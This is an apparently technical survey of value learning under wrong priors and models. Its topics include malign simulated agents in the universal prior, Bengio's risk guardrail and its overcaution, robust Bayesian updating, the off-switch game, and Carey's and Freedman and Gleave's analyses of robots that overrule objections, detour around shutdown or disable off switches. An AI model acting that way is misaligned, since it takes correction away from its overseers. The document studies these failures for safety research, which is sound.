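No computer can calculate Solomonoff's prior, because that would require knowing what every program eventually outputs, including programs that run forever. A real learner has to approximate it, and any computable approximation omits something. One omission is a program that runs the learner and, like the counter-strategy in matching pennies, produces whichever outcome the learner considers less likely.

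A learner that acts in the world also has to predict a world that contains it. AIXI isn't computable, so an environment with AIXI inside it may not belong to AIXI's own hypothesis class. Reflective oracles remove this circularity in theory, but no program can compute them either. Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that the world is much more complicated than any probability distribution a machine can use explicitly, because the machine is a small part of it. He therefore doubts that realizability can hold for a real value learner. In practice, a designer can only have a prior that is broad by ordinary standards, so it is important to know what a broad prior achieves when it doesn't cover every possibility.

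### Hypotheses with agents inside them

A broad prior might also include actively harmful hypotheses. In his 2016 essay *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano considers programs that simulate a whole universe and then read their predictions from some place in it. If the universe runs for long enough, intelligent beings might evolve, and some might work out that people elsewhere rely on a universal prior for important decisions. They could then put accurate predictions where the program reads, until a false one would serve their purposes.

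Christiano argues that this roundabout program could be shorter than the intended one, which would give it more weight under the prior. The intended program needs bits to pick out one camera's data from everything else in our universe. The roundabout program doesn't have to specify which data to imitate, because the beings would choose the data on which important decisions depend.

If their program were ten bits shorter than the honest one, it would start about 1,000 times as probable and remain so while both predicted correctly. The false prediction would then add about 7 nats to the learner's loss, and the manipulative hypothesis would lose nearly all its weight. The dominance bound allows such an error at any time, because it only limits the total loss to 69 nats. If the prediction concerned whether an irreversible plan was safe, a single error could be enough to cause permanent harm.

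This argument is speculative. It depends on what simple universes contain, what their inhabitants would want, and whether they could identify our decisions, and nobody can check these things by computing the prior. A prior that also penalised running time would count against programs that simulate universes, although the correct hypothesis about our own universe might be penalised too. Demski raises a less exotic version in the comments on his post. A rich enough class of world models or possible human utility functions will contain some hypotheses that search for ways to achieve a goal, and a designer may have to reason about them as if they were opponents.

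### How much weight is enough

Even if none of this goes wrong and the prior gives the user's true utility function a reasonable probability, the machine may still be subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of an approximate measure to stop tracking what people care about once someone optimises it hard. Armstrong had argued that a machine avoids this problem if it properly accounts for all its uncertainty about human values. In a post written partly in reply, Demski argues that adding up many somewhat wrong utility functions gives another somewhat wrong function, and that it isn't clear why that one should be safe to optimise.

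His analysis of "enough weight" shows why the probability of the true utility function matters. Suppose every utility function ranges from 0 to 1 and the true one has probability 0.4. Plan A is worth 0 under the true function and 1 under all the others, so its expected value is 0.6. Plan B is worth 1 under the true function and 0.3 under the others, so its expected value is 0.4 + 0.18 = 0.58. The machine picks A and gives the user nothing she wants. Only a probability above one half rules this out in general, because a plan worth 0 under the true function then scores below one half and a plan worth 1 scores above it. A broad prior divides its probability among many utility functions, so the true one is less likely to reach that level before evidence has narrowed the possibilities.

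Demski grants that this is the worst case. Hypotheses that fit the same evidence should give similar scores to many plans, which makes it hard to find a plan that scores well under most of them and fails completely under one. But their scores are most similar for plans like those on which people have already given feedback. The scores differ more for unfamiliar plans, of which there are many more, so a powerful optimiser may find one that scores extremely high under most hypotheses and zero under the true one.

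Another commenter replied that the machine would ask before carrying out such a plan, because a single plausible objection to the plan is enough to make an answer valuable. Demski thinks this holds for moderately capable systems. But asking uses resources, and eventually the answers no longer help distinguish between the remaining hypotheses. The machine then optimises the mixture of those hypotheses.

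Armstrong agrees that the argument needs realizability, meaning that the true utility function is in the hypothesis class, but says he can guarantee this by construction. He defines the desired utility function as the output of a specified process that uses normative assumptions to turn observations of a person into values. The correct function is then in the class by definition, provided the class is large enough to contain anything the process could produce. He adds that the machine does not have to foresee every future problem, but needs values that would let it recognise a problem if one arose.

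This moves the risk to the normative assumptions. If they wrongly classify a habit as a wish, the process still has a well-defined output, and the machine can become certain of it, but it isn't what the person wants. Demski replied that he expected methods that don't assume realizability to give a more robust process, partly because people don't exactly have utility functions. He added that he might not yet have fully absorbed Armstrong's point.

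Armstrong also replies that the threshold of one half applies only if the true function is roughly linear in resources. Many people think human values are fragile, meaning that losing one key ingredient, such as freedom, would ruin an otherwise good outcome. If the machine has this information about the true function, sacrificing that function completely carries a very large expected loss, even if its probability is low.

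To see the size of this effect, suppose a machine divides a budget among several goods, and under each hypothesis a different good is the only one that matters. The true hypothesis has probability 0.1, and the most probable one has 0.2. If value is proportional to the money spent, the machine spends everything on the most probable hypothesis's good. If value is the logarithm of the money spent, the best division gives each good a share equal to its hypothesis's probability, so the good that actually matters gets 10%. Demski mentions a rule with the same result, which raises each utility to the power of its probability and multiplies them together, so reducing one of them to zero is never worthwhile. He expects this rule to have problems of its own.

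Steep losses do answer the claim that a minority hypothesis gets no protection, but they protect it only if the machine's version of the true function includes them. A universal class also contains hypotheses that assign steep losses to every kind of outcome. For each function that treats a loss of freedom as a disaster, another of similar length treats freedom itself as the disaster. No plan can avoid all the disasters, so the protection again depends on the prior and the evidence having nearly eliminated the perverse functions. Armstrong and Demski ended with similar views, agreeing that further assumptions about values would reduce the problem and that it was unclear whether such assumptions could remove it.

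In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers to the field, worked through numerical cases in its *AISC team report*. The team confirmed that a machine's chosen plans would not turn out systematically worse than it predicted if it had ideal beliefs about its own errors, and found that they would if those beliefs were wrong.

Suppose, for example, that the true values of plans are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the robot sees each value plus a normally distributed random error with standard deviation s. The best estimate of a plan's value is then its observed score divided by 1 + s². A familiar plan with a score of 2 and s = 0.5 has an expected value of 1.6. An unusual plan with a score of 5 but s = 3 has an expected value of only 0.5. A robot that assumes s = 0.5 for both plans estimates the unusual one at 4 and chooses it. Adding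 a prior over s helps only if that prior is good, and the team expected additional layers of this kind not to help.

### Listening to the most cautious theory

The commenter who debated Demski also proposed a weaker requirement than realizability. The class needn't contain the person's actual preferences, as long as every plan the person would veto is unacceptable under at least one hypothesis in the class. A broad prior seems likely to meet this requirement, but if one such hypothesis is enough to block a plan, a universal class blocks every plan.

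Bengio and colleagues study how plausible a theory of the world must be for its estimate of the risk of harm to count. They assume that exactly one of several theories is correct. Averaging the theories' estimates can understate the risk, because the incorrect theories can outweigh the correct one. Taking the highest estimate can't understate the risk, but it allows an absurd theory to rule out a safe action. Bengio and colleagues therefore take the highest estimate among theories that are sufficiently probable given the data.

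The main result for dependent data relies on a lower bound on the true theory's posterior probability. If the true theory has prior probability p, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δ × p. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ × p, the guardrail always keeps the true theory, with probability at least 1 − δ. The highest risk estimate among the theories it keeps is then at least as high as the true risk, and the guardrail can reject any action whose highest estimate is above a chosen threshold.

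The guarantee requires p to be positive, and a broad prior makes the guardrail more cautious. If the true theory takes 100 bits to describe and δ = 0.05, α has to be below about 4 × 10^(−32), so the guardrail must take into account extremely improbable theories. The paper lists overcaution as its first open problem, because simple theories that fit even a very large dataset may still treat harmless actions as harmful.

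A small experiment shows the trade-off. An agent chooses among ten options in episodes of up to 25 steps, and an episode ends in an explosion if a reward exceeds a limit. The agent starts with 1,024 equally probable rules for the rewards, which always include the true one. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected very few actions, and explosions were common. Intermediate values did about as well as averaging the risk over the posterior. The guarantee covers only values of α below 1/1,024. At high values, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous option.

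If the true theory is missing, p is zero and no value of α qualifies. The theories that fit the data best can then all underestimate the harm. For example, none of the document assistant's hypotheses counted a copy of a private file as a harm, so the upload would have been allowed under even the most cautious of them.

Later work from the same research programme keeps the assumption, requiring the hypothesis class to contain at least one correct causal model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The system treats most text as evidence that someone made a claim, not that the claim is true, and its training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted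 odds of harm too much. Bengio and colleagues justify the requirement by the generality of language, mathematics and code, and by a prior that favours short descriptions.

Their safety theorem concerns whether training might produce a dangerous predictor. It multiplies two numbers: the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss before training starts, and the most that training can increase that share. They expect both numbers to be small because causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, 10,000 independent errors with a probability of 1% each have a joint probability of 10^(−20,000), although the theorem doesn't assume independence.

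That reasoning doesn't cover a misspecified posterior. If the hypothesis class omits a consideration, the same error appears, without any coincidence, in every conversation where that consideration matters. Bengio and colleagues accept that misspecification, scarce data or a bad prior can make the posterior wrong, and they define danger by the posterior's own estimates of harm. They also assume that mechanisms capable of a difficult, harmful plan have little probability under a broad prior. Christiano's argument about simulated universes gives a reason to doubt this assumption, and neither side has a calculation that would settle the question.

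### Hypotheses that leave things open

Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses has to predict everything the learner will ever see. Bengio and colleagues list partial theories among their open problems, because a person deciding whether something is dangerous usually imagines a short story about what could go wrong and doesn't need a model of the whole universe. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, builds partial theories into the mathematics by making each hypothesis a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A hypothesis might fix the pattern of every second observation, for example, and allow the rest to be anything. It is true if the set contains the real process, which is a much weaker requirement than specifying the process exactly.

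The learner judges a policy by its worst expected result over the set:

value of π = minimum over P in the set of E_P[utility of π]

Suppose a robot knows only that quiet cleaning satisfies its owner between 60% and 70% of the time, and fast cleaning between 40% and 95%. A Bayesian robot with a uniform prior over these ranges would expect 65% from quiet cleaning and 67.5% from fast, so it would clean fast. An infra-Bayesian robot compares the worst cases, 60% and 40%, and cleans quietly. It can count on at least 60% even if the owner's reactions depend on something it has no concept of, such as her shifts at work, provided the rate stays within the stated range. A learner can also put a prior on many partial hypotheses and weight their worst cases by that prior. Under suitable conditions, including that it can recover from early mistakes, it eventually does about as well as if it had known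 from the start which hypothesis was true.

The partial hypothesis must still be true, and it must constrain what the person cares about. If the document assistant's set allows every possible attitude to a copied file, each option has a terrible worst case and the rule gives no reason to choose between them. Narrowing the set enough to guide action requires assumptions about her values, and those assumptions may exclude her true attitude.

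## Updating rules designed for wrong models

Infra-Bayesianism changes what a hypothesis is. Many statisticians instead keep ordinary hypotheses and change the update rule, so that a wrong model does less damage. The document assistant is a useful test case for these rules. Its user cares only about privacy, but its hypotheses are only about speed. After 20 choices, it had 12 nats of evidence that she wants slowness rather than speed, or odds of 163,000 to 1.

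### Raising the likelihood to a power

The simplest change gives the likelihood an exponent η, called the learning rate:

P(θ | D, η) ∝ P(D | θ)^η × P(θ)

Setting η = 1 gives Bayes' rule, and setting η = 0 keeps the learner at its prior. Values in between give a tempered posterior. Because η multiplies all the evidence, η = 0.1 reduces the assistant's 12 nats to 1.2 and its odds to about 3 to 1.

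Tempering gives the assistant a reason to ask questions again. It now assigns a probability of about 0.15 to the user wanting speed, so a truthful answer to "speed or slowness?" is worth about 0.15, compared with 0.000006 before. But the effect is temporary, because after 200 choices in the same proportion the evidence is back to 12 nats and the odds are back to 163,000 to 1. A fixed exponent makes more sense when observations are repeated. If the 20 choices were five choices, each made four times, η = 1/4 would count each choice once.

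Tempering doesn't change what the assistant does if it can't ask. Its three hypotheses started out equally likely, so its choice between the slow website and the fast program depends only on the sign of the log odds, which multiplying by η doesn't change. If the user keeps ordering the fast program, the tempered assistant still overrules her first eleven orders.

### Tolerating a fixed amount of misfit

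Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, use an exponent that shrinks as data accumulate. They suppose that one of the hypotheses generates ideal data and that some small corruption turns these into the data the learner sees. Ordinary Bayesian updating treats the two datasets as identical. Miller and Dunson assume only that they are close, with a KL divergence below some unknown limit. They give this limit an exponential prior with mean 1/α. The resulting coarsened posterior is approximately

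P(θ | D, α) ∝ P(D | θ)^(α/(α + n)) × P(θ)

so n observations count as nα/(α + n), which is always less than α.

Miller and Dunson's example tests whether a coin is fair. Half the prior probability is on exactly 50% heads, and the other half is spread evenly over every possible chance of heads. If recording errors raise the share of heads to 51%, the ordinary posterior odds against a fair coin are about 2 million to 1 after 100,000 tosses. To tolerate a shift of about two percentage points, they set α = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. The coarsened probability of a fair coin then levels off at about 96%. If the share of heads is 56%, well outside the tolerance, it falls to about 0.3%.

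Each choice adds 0.6 nats of evidence on average. With α = 5, the assistant's exponent after 20 choices is 5/25 = 0.2, which reduces the total from 12 nats to 2.4, or odds of 11 to 1. However many choices the assistant sees, the total stays below 5 × 0.6 = 3 nats on average, or about 20 to 1. The assistant never becomes more than 69% sure that she wants slowness, compared with 97% after 20 choices under Bayes' rule. But slowness is still the leading hypothesis. The assistant expects the website to be worth 0.58 more to her than the program, and it uploads the file unless it asks first. If a question lowers her utility by 0.05, the assistant would ask after 20 choices but stop asking after about 30.

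The limit also applies when the model is right. If another user really wanted slowness, the assistant's odds would level off at about 10 to 1, no matter how long it watched her. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that excessive uncertainty is the main disadvantage of their method.

Choosing α is harder for a value learner than for someone tossing coins. Setting α = 5 allows for an average misfit of 0.2 nats per choice, but the assistant's misfit looks much smaller. The user picks the slower service 80% of the time, while the slowness hypothesis predicts 73%, a divergence of 0.013 nats. A designer who relied on that figure would set α at about 78, and the odds after 20 choices would be about 14,000 to 1.

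Coarsening can help when a learner explains small irregularities by making its model more complicated. Miller and Dunson fitted a mixture of bell curves to data from two slightly skewed groups. As the data accumulated, the number of inferred groups kept growing under the ordinary posterior but settled at two under the coarsened posterior. A value learner that explains behaviour by a mixture of motives could infer spurious motives in the same way.

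In *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026), Li, Nguyen and Lai found that coarsening was often robust but could fail in simple situations. They note that choosing the tolerance can take dozens of runs of a sampling algorithm. *Robustifying likelihoods by optimistically re-weighting data* (2023) proposes weighting observations individually instead of giving them all the same exponent. A value learner that gave less weight to choices its model explained badly might discount the user's four fast choices, the only ones that favour privacy over slowness.

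### A regression in which standard Bayes fails

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) shows that a Bayesian learner can do badly even when its class contains a hypothesis that makes good predictions. In the paper's simulations, the learner recovered only after very large amounts of data, although Berk's theorem might suggest that it would soon settle on that hypothesis.

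The learner predicts a number from up to 50 features, without knowing how many matter. Four do, each with a weight of 0.1. Each observation has a 50% chance of being "easy", with every feature and the outcome equal to zero, and is otherwise noisy. The learner wrongly assumes that the noise level is the same for every observation. One of its hypotheses has the right weights and the right average noise, and no other hypothesis has a smaller KL divergence from the truth.

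Although the easy points fit the correct weights perfectly, standard Bayes favoured models with too many features, predicted badly and overestimated its own accuracy. It needed even more data to recover with 100 candidate features than with 50. When the noise was constant, it worked very well with either number. A person whose choices are automatic in some situations and erratic in others would similarly violate the assumption of a constant β.

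The problem arises because a Bayesian learner's forecast averages over many hypotheses. The overfitted models make similar predictions at noiseless points and different ones at noisy points, so their average forecast is narrow at the first and wide at the second. This average can therefore give the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis does, even though it predicts the outcomes less accurately.

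Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy, SafeBayes, tries a series of values of η, from 1 down to 1/256 in their main experiment. For each value, it goes through the data in order, computes the tempered posterior from the earlier observations, and adds up

score(η) = Σ (average of −ln P(xᵢ | θ), with θ drawn from that posterior)

SafeBayes then picks the η with the lowest total loss. It scores each hypothesis separately and averages the losses, whereas the usual Bayesian method scores the hypotheses' average forecast. The two scores are close if the posterior is concentrated on hypotheses that agree about the data. If the posterior is spread over hypotheses that disagree, the SafeBayes score is worse than the usual one, and SafeBayes tends to choose a smaller η. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian score tends to give a value close to 1, which doesn't solve the problem.

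In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves and 100 observations, SafeBayes set η to about 0.4 and predicted well. In the main experiments, it did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and only slightly worse when the model was right. Grünwald and van Ommen call their wrong-model experiment "evilly chosen" and say that researchers still need to study whether real data cause similar failures.

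SafeBayes wouldn't help the document assistant. If the user's four fast choices are spread evenly among the 20, SafeBayes picks η = 1 and leaves the odds at 163,000 to 1, because the assistant's posterior quickly concentrates on the hypothesis that best predicts her choices.

### Replacing the likelihood with a loss

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, do without a full observation model. The designer chooses a loss ℓ(θ, x), which measures how badly θ does on observation x, and a weight w. The learner then updates by

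P(θ | x) ∝ exp(−w × ℓ(θ, x)) × P(θ)

The update is Bayes' rule if the loss is the negative log-likelihood and w = 1. If the loss is the distance |θ − x|, the learner estimates a median without having to model the whole distribution.

Bissiri and colleagues derive the rule by choosing the new distribution that minimises the expected loss plus the KL divergence from the prior. They prove that the penalty must be KL divergence for updating on observations one at a time to give the same result as updating on all of them together. The approximate coarsened update gives a different result if the learner applies it to each batch separately. With α = 5, 20 choices taken together count as four, but two batches of ten count as 6.7 in total. To avoid this, the assistant would have to keep the whole record and recalculate from the start.

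Suppose the designer gives each hypothesis a loss of 1 whenever the user chooses against it, and gives "does not care about speed" a loss of ½ for every choice. After 20 choices, slowness has a loss of 4, speed 16 and indifference 10. The log odds of slowness over speed are 12w, so w = 1 gives 12 nats again and w = 0.1 gives 1.2. The new rule doesn't determine w. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the designer must calibrate w against the prior for the results to keep their meaning as probabilities.

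*When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) gives a test for whether a loss-based posterior is also an ordinary Bayesian one. The sum of exp(−w × ℓ) over everything the learner might observe must be the same for every hypothesis. In the example with w = 1, the sum is 1 + e⁻¹ ≈ 1.37 for both slowness and speed but 2e^(−½) ≈ 1.21 for indifference, so no observation model would turn this update into Bayes' rule.

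McAlinn and Takanashi interpret such a posterior as a rule for choosing at random among actions. An agent that only minimised expected loss would put all its probability on the best action, so the remaining spread reflects a penalty for moving away from the starting distribution. This matters if uncertainty is supposed to make a machine cautious. The assistant decides whether to ask by multiplying probabilities by values, and if its posterior isn't a set of beliefs, the designer's choice of w may determine how much it asks. The designer can calibrate w to produce sensible behaviour, but would then have to justify that behaviour separately.

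### Correcting the width of an interval

Another repair keeps the estimate and corrects the uncertainty around it. Bissiri and colleagues mention the economist Ulrich Müller among those who use sandwich estimators for this purpose. A sandwich estimator uses the data to judge how much an estimate really varies between samples. For one unknown quantity,

variance of the estimate ≈ J / (n × H²)

where H measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak, per observation, and J is how much its slope varies between observations. If the model is right, J equals H and the formula reduces to the usual variance, 1/(nH).

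For the learner that assumed its measurements had a standard deviation of 1 when it was really 3, H = 1 and J = 9, so the sandwich correction triples the width of its 95% interval and raises the coverage from 49% to 95%. Tempering with η = 1/9 would do the same. With several unknown quantities, a single η usually can't correct every interval's width, but the sandwich formula can adjust each one separately.

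The correction doesn't help if the estimate is centred on the wrong value, as it was for the owner who pressed the quiet button out of habit. The model can match any rate of pressing with some value of θ, so if her presses are independent, J equals H and the correction changes nothing. With enough data, the robot's interval narrows around its wrong estimate of −0.75 and excludes the true value, −1.

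### Nearly identical models with opposite conclusions

These rules are most useful if a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong posterior. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, prove that this can fail in an extreme way. They start with an example where it holds, a bag containing 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. If a coin drawn at random lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the unfair one is about 0.91. Miscounting the coins by two or slightly misjudging their fairness hardly changes this probability.

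The document assistant is in a similar position, because its user chooses between two options. If its 73% and 27% predictions for people who want slowness or speed are each off by up to one percentage point, the 12 nats could be anywhere from 11.4 to 12.6.

The problem arises with finely measured continuous data. In one of Owhadi and colleagues' examples, a learner estimates the average of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 after one measurement of 0.5. In the first model, raising the parameter θ from 0 to 1 shifts probability from low values to high ones. The second model is almost the same, but for every θ below 0.999 it makes values in a narrow range around 0.5 a billion times less likely. Before the measurement, both models give an estimate of about 0.5. Afterwards, the first still gives about 0.5, but the second gives nearly 1, because the measurement is reasonably probable only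 if θ is above 0.999. A third model, with the exception for θ near 0 instead, would give nearly 0.

Owhadi and colleagues measure closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Narrowing the gap can make the two models arbitrarily close. They prove in general that, for any allowed distance and any amount of data, sufficiently fine measurements let nearby models produce posterior estimates at least as far apart as the extremes the original prior allowed. The measurements have to be fine enough to fit inside the gap. If the instrument shows only that the value lies between 0.4 and 0.6, removing a thin slice of that range hardly changes the range's probability. The theorem also holds for the Prokhorov distance, which treats small shifts in the measured values as small changes.

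Specifying some features of the prior doesn't remove the problem. In Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2018), *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, the designer fixes a prior for the distribution's first k moments, meaning its average, its average square and so on, but leaves the rest open. As measurements get finer, the possible posterior estimates of the average spread out to cover everything from 0 to 1. However, the precision needed can be absurd. In one version with a single measurement, the highest estimate is at least

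1 − 4e × (2kδ/e)^(1/(2k + 1))

where δ is the measurement error. For this formula to guarantee an estimate of 0.9, δ must be about one millionth if k = 1, and about 10^(−23) if k = 5. Owhadi and colleagues themselves suggest that, at a fixed measurement precision, the problem may disappear once the prior specifies enough moments.

One could object that nobody would choose a model with a gap exactly where the data turned out to be. One reply is that a sensitivity analysis always looks for the worst prior given the data, and that such priors show where inference is unstable. Another argument is that this instability comes with the ability to learn. If every candidate distribution gave the data the same probability, the posterior would be stable but would never move from the prior. In one example, the learner's prior probability for an event is at most ½, and the probability of each observation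 can differ from a benchmark by up to 5% in either direction. With sufficiently fine measurements, the highest possible posterior probability is about 0.88 after 20 observations and above 0.9999 after 100.

A more hopeful answer is to measure closeness by the models' log-likelihoods for the actual data. If these differ by at most ε nats under every hypothesis, the models' posterior odds differ by at most a factor of e^(2ε), so the conclusions are close when ε is small. The gap model fails this condition because it changes some log-likelihoods by about 21 nats. Björn Sprungk proved more general stability results in 2020. They don't contradict the brittleness theorems, because two models can be very close in total variation and still assign very different probabilities to one precise measurement.

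Small errors can still add up. If a model's log-likelihood is off by at most 0.05 nats per observation, ε could reach 5 after 100 observations, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 22,000.

Among value learners, the brittleness theorems are most relevant to robots that learn from exact movements or forces. Their mechanism resembles the example Hong and colleagues constructed, in which a person overweights a tiny window of actions. A designer could sort each push into one of a few broad categories, which would discard some information but make it harder for an unnoticed detail of the model to reverse the conclusion. Sorting wouldn't address larger errors, such as mistaking a habit for a preference.

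### Checking a set of priors

Robust Bayesian analysis, which the statistician James Berger helped develop, uses a set of reasonable priors instead of one. The analyst updates each prior and reports the lowest and highest posterior values of the quantity of interest. If every value in that range supports the same decision, the choice of prior within the set doesn't affect it.

This check would help the robot that couldn't tell whether its owner disliked noise or worried about her wooden floor. Suppose the designer allows the floor hypothesis any prior probability from 1% to 50%. The past cleanings don't change the odds, so the posterior covers the same range. With a loss of 20 for a scratched floor and 1 for an hour of noise, the robot should fit the silent disc if the floor hypothesis has a probability below 1/21, or about 5%, and the loud brush if it is higher. Either choice could be best,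 depending on where in this range the probability lies, so the robot should ask her before fitting either.

The document assistant would pass the same check. If its prior odds for slowness over speed ranged from 1:100 to 100:1, its posterior odds after 20 choices would range from about 1,600:1 to 16 million:1. Every prior in the set would lead it to upload the file, because none gives any probability to her wanting privacy.

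## Whether the failure is gradual or catastrophic

A false belief does no harm until the learner acts on it. The robot that mistakes its owner's habit for a preference cleans quietly when she would rather have it done fast, and she loses a few minutes a day. When the document assistant shares a private file, the disclosure can't be undone. How much harm a mistake does depends on what the learner does with its belief and on whether the person can stop it, which the learner's uncertainty was supposed to make easier.

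### The off-switch game

In the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analyse, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the human knows better than the robot what the act is worth to her.

Suppose a household robot plans to throw out a box of old papers. It gives a probability of 99% to this being worth 1 to its owner and 1% to it being worth −10, because she needs something in the box. She gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. The robot's expected values are

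act at once: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−10) = 0.89

wait: 0.99 × 0.95 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.05 × (−10) ≈ 0.94

so it waits. If she objects, Bayes' rule gives

P(she needs the papers | objection) = (0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.16

The expected value of throwing out the box falls to −0.77, and the robot stops.

Without the 1% hypothesis that she needs the papers, acting is worth 1 and waiting only 0.95, so the robot doesn't wait. If she objects anyway, the robot still assigns zero probability to her needing the papers. It treats her objection as one of the 5% of answers that are mistakes and throws out the box, however often she repeats herself.

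A bad prior causes a milder version of this failure. With a prior probability of 0.1%, the robot again prefers to act at once, and a single objection still leaves the act with an expected value of about 0.8. A second objection stops it if her mistakes are independent. The robot has no reason to wait when the prior probability is below about 0.5%, but enough objections can still change its plan unless that probability is zero.

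Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about the act's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

benefit of waiting = σ² × (how steeply her approval rises with the act's value, on average) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess)

The second term is what the robot would lose if shutdowns came at random, and the first is what it gains because they are not random. As σ² shrinks to zero, only the loss remains, so a robot that is certain of the act's value has a reason to wait only if the human never makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when the human has limited rationality, only an uncertain robot will keep its off switch working.

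A robot is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. Making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants also has a drawback. In their simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more acts to choose from. They also note that the off switch is the robot's only source of information in their game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, get the information it needs from them, and then decide.

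### A sign error in the reward function

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work. Carey (2017) examines it in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, using the example of a robot that infers a parameter θ from a human's instructions. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky act is worth 2 − 52θ (either 2 or −50), and a safe act is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programming error has changed the minus sign to a plus. The faulty robot is still uncertain about θ and has the correct prior over it, but it prefers the risky act whichever value it infers.

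The faulty robot meets θ = 1 in 5% of games, which contributes −2.5 to the human's average payoff. Even with perfect instructions, that average is about −1.05. Letting her order a shutdown after the risky act doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects a positive reward from continuing. If the robot is hard-coded to obey the order, she can ask for the safe act and order a shutdown if the robot does anything else. This earns her 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, which raises her average payoff to 0.9.

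Carey then lets the robot take a route that avoids the situation where the shutdown order works. In four scenarios, the robot must obey a shutdown order that reaches it, and the designer tries different rewards for shutting down.

| Reward for shutting down | Effect of the detour on the robot's reward | What happens | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No gain or loss | The faulty robot takes the detour | Negative |
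| Large | No gain or loss | Faulty and working robots both shut down | Zero |
| What the robot expected from continuing | Small loss | The faulty robot accepts shutdown | Positive |
| What the robot expected from continuing | Small gain | The faulty robot takes the detour | Negative |

The last two rows differ only in whether the robot loses or gains a little from the detour. Carey thinks a gain is just as realistic, since a robot might find another use for the parts of its shutdown mechanism.

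These games show that a disaster is possible, but not how likely it is, and their results depend on the payoffs chosen. If the worst result were −10 instead of −50, the first game would be worth about 0.95 to the human, even with the bug. Carey argues that an off switch exists for the case where everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the prior, the reward function and the list of actions all being free of serious errors. This is a reply to the objection that any method fails if programmers implement it wrongly. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a robot with no incentive to remove it.

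Tests for misspecification, such as Milli and colleagues' trial period of obedience, can miss such errors too. Carey imagines a robot that can't distinguish a good act from a bad one and represents both as a single action. During the trial, the person always picks the good act, so the robot predicts this "action" perfectly and passes. After the trial, it performs the bad act every time, so if the good act was shutting down, it will never shut down.

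### Robots that disobey but pause

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave examine less drastic changes to the off-switch game, relaxing three assumptions of the original result one at a time. A corrigible machine is one that accepts correction, and CIRL is the original name for assistance games.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, and in the first the robot proposes an act and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly concludes that the act is bad, but another act might be good, and shutting down would mean giving up the other 99 rounds. So it stays on, does nothing for a round, and then proposes the alternative. The robot has disobeyed her, although it never carries out the act she rejected. Giving her a third possible answer, "wait", solves the problem, because she can then reject one act without rejecting all of them.

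If the human makes mistakes, the robot will sometimes do better by overruling her, and she is likely to make more mistakes as plans get longer and harder to judge. Asking her about one small act at a time might help, but a commenter on the post points out that small acts can also be hard to judge, since nobody can tell what will follow from a few bits sent over an internet connection.

Questions also take time and attention, so even a good assistant sometimes acts without asking, although it still stops when told to. In the example of the old papers, waiting is worth only about 0.05 more than acting, so the robot wouldn't wait if the burden of the interruption on its owner outweighed that difference.

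Freedman and Gleave conclude that the guarantee is fragile but the failures are often mild. Their disobedient robots typically pause, look for more information or fall back on caution, and are unlikely to go ahead with a plan the human has just rejected. They call this near-corrigible behaviour and suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

The finding has an important limit because the robot's model of the human is right or nearly right in all three variations. A commenter on the post argues that an irrational human causes little trouble if the robot has an exact model of her irrationality, and that the serious problems come from a wrong model or prior. Gleave agrees that misspecification is a real problem. If an assistant is convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream, it may explain away her request for chocolate as a bias against admitting to plain tastes.

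Correction can also fail when the true objective is in the hypothesis class. In a block-building game from *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot each have one block left to place, and the robot considers two target shapes. Someone building the first shape must put her block at the side, while someone building the second may put it at the side or on top. A side placement is therefore twice as likely under the first shape, and if the robot gave that shape a prior probability b,

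P(first shape | side) = 2b / (1 + b)

If b is below 1/3, this stays below 1/2. The robot then completes the second shape whatever she does, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help.

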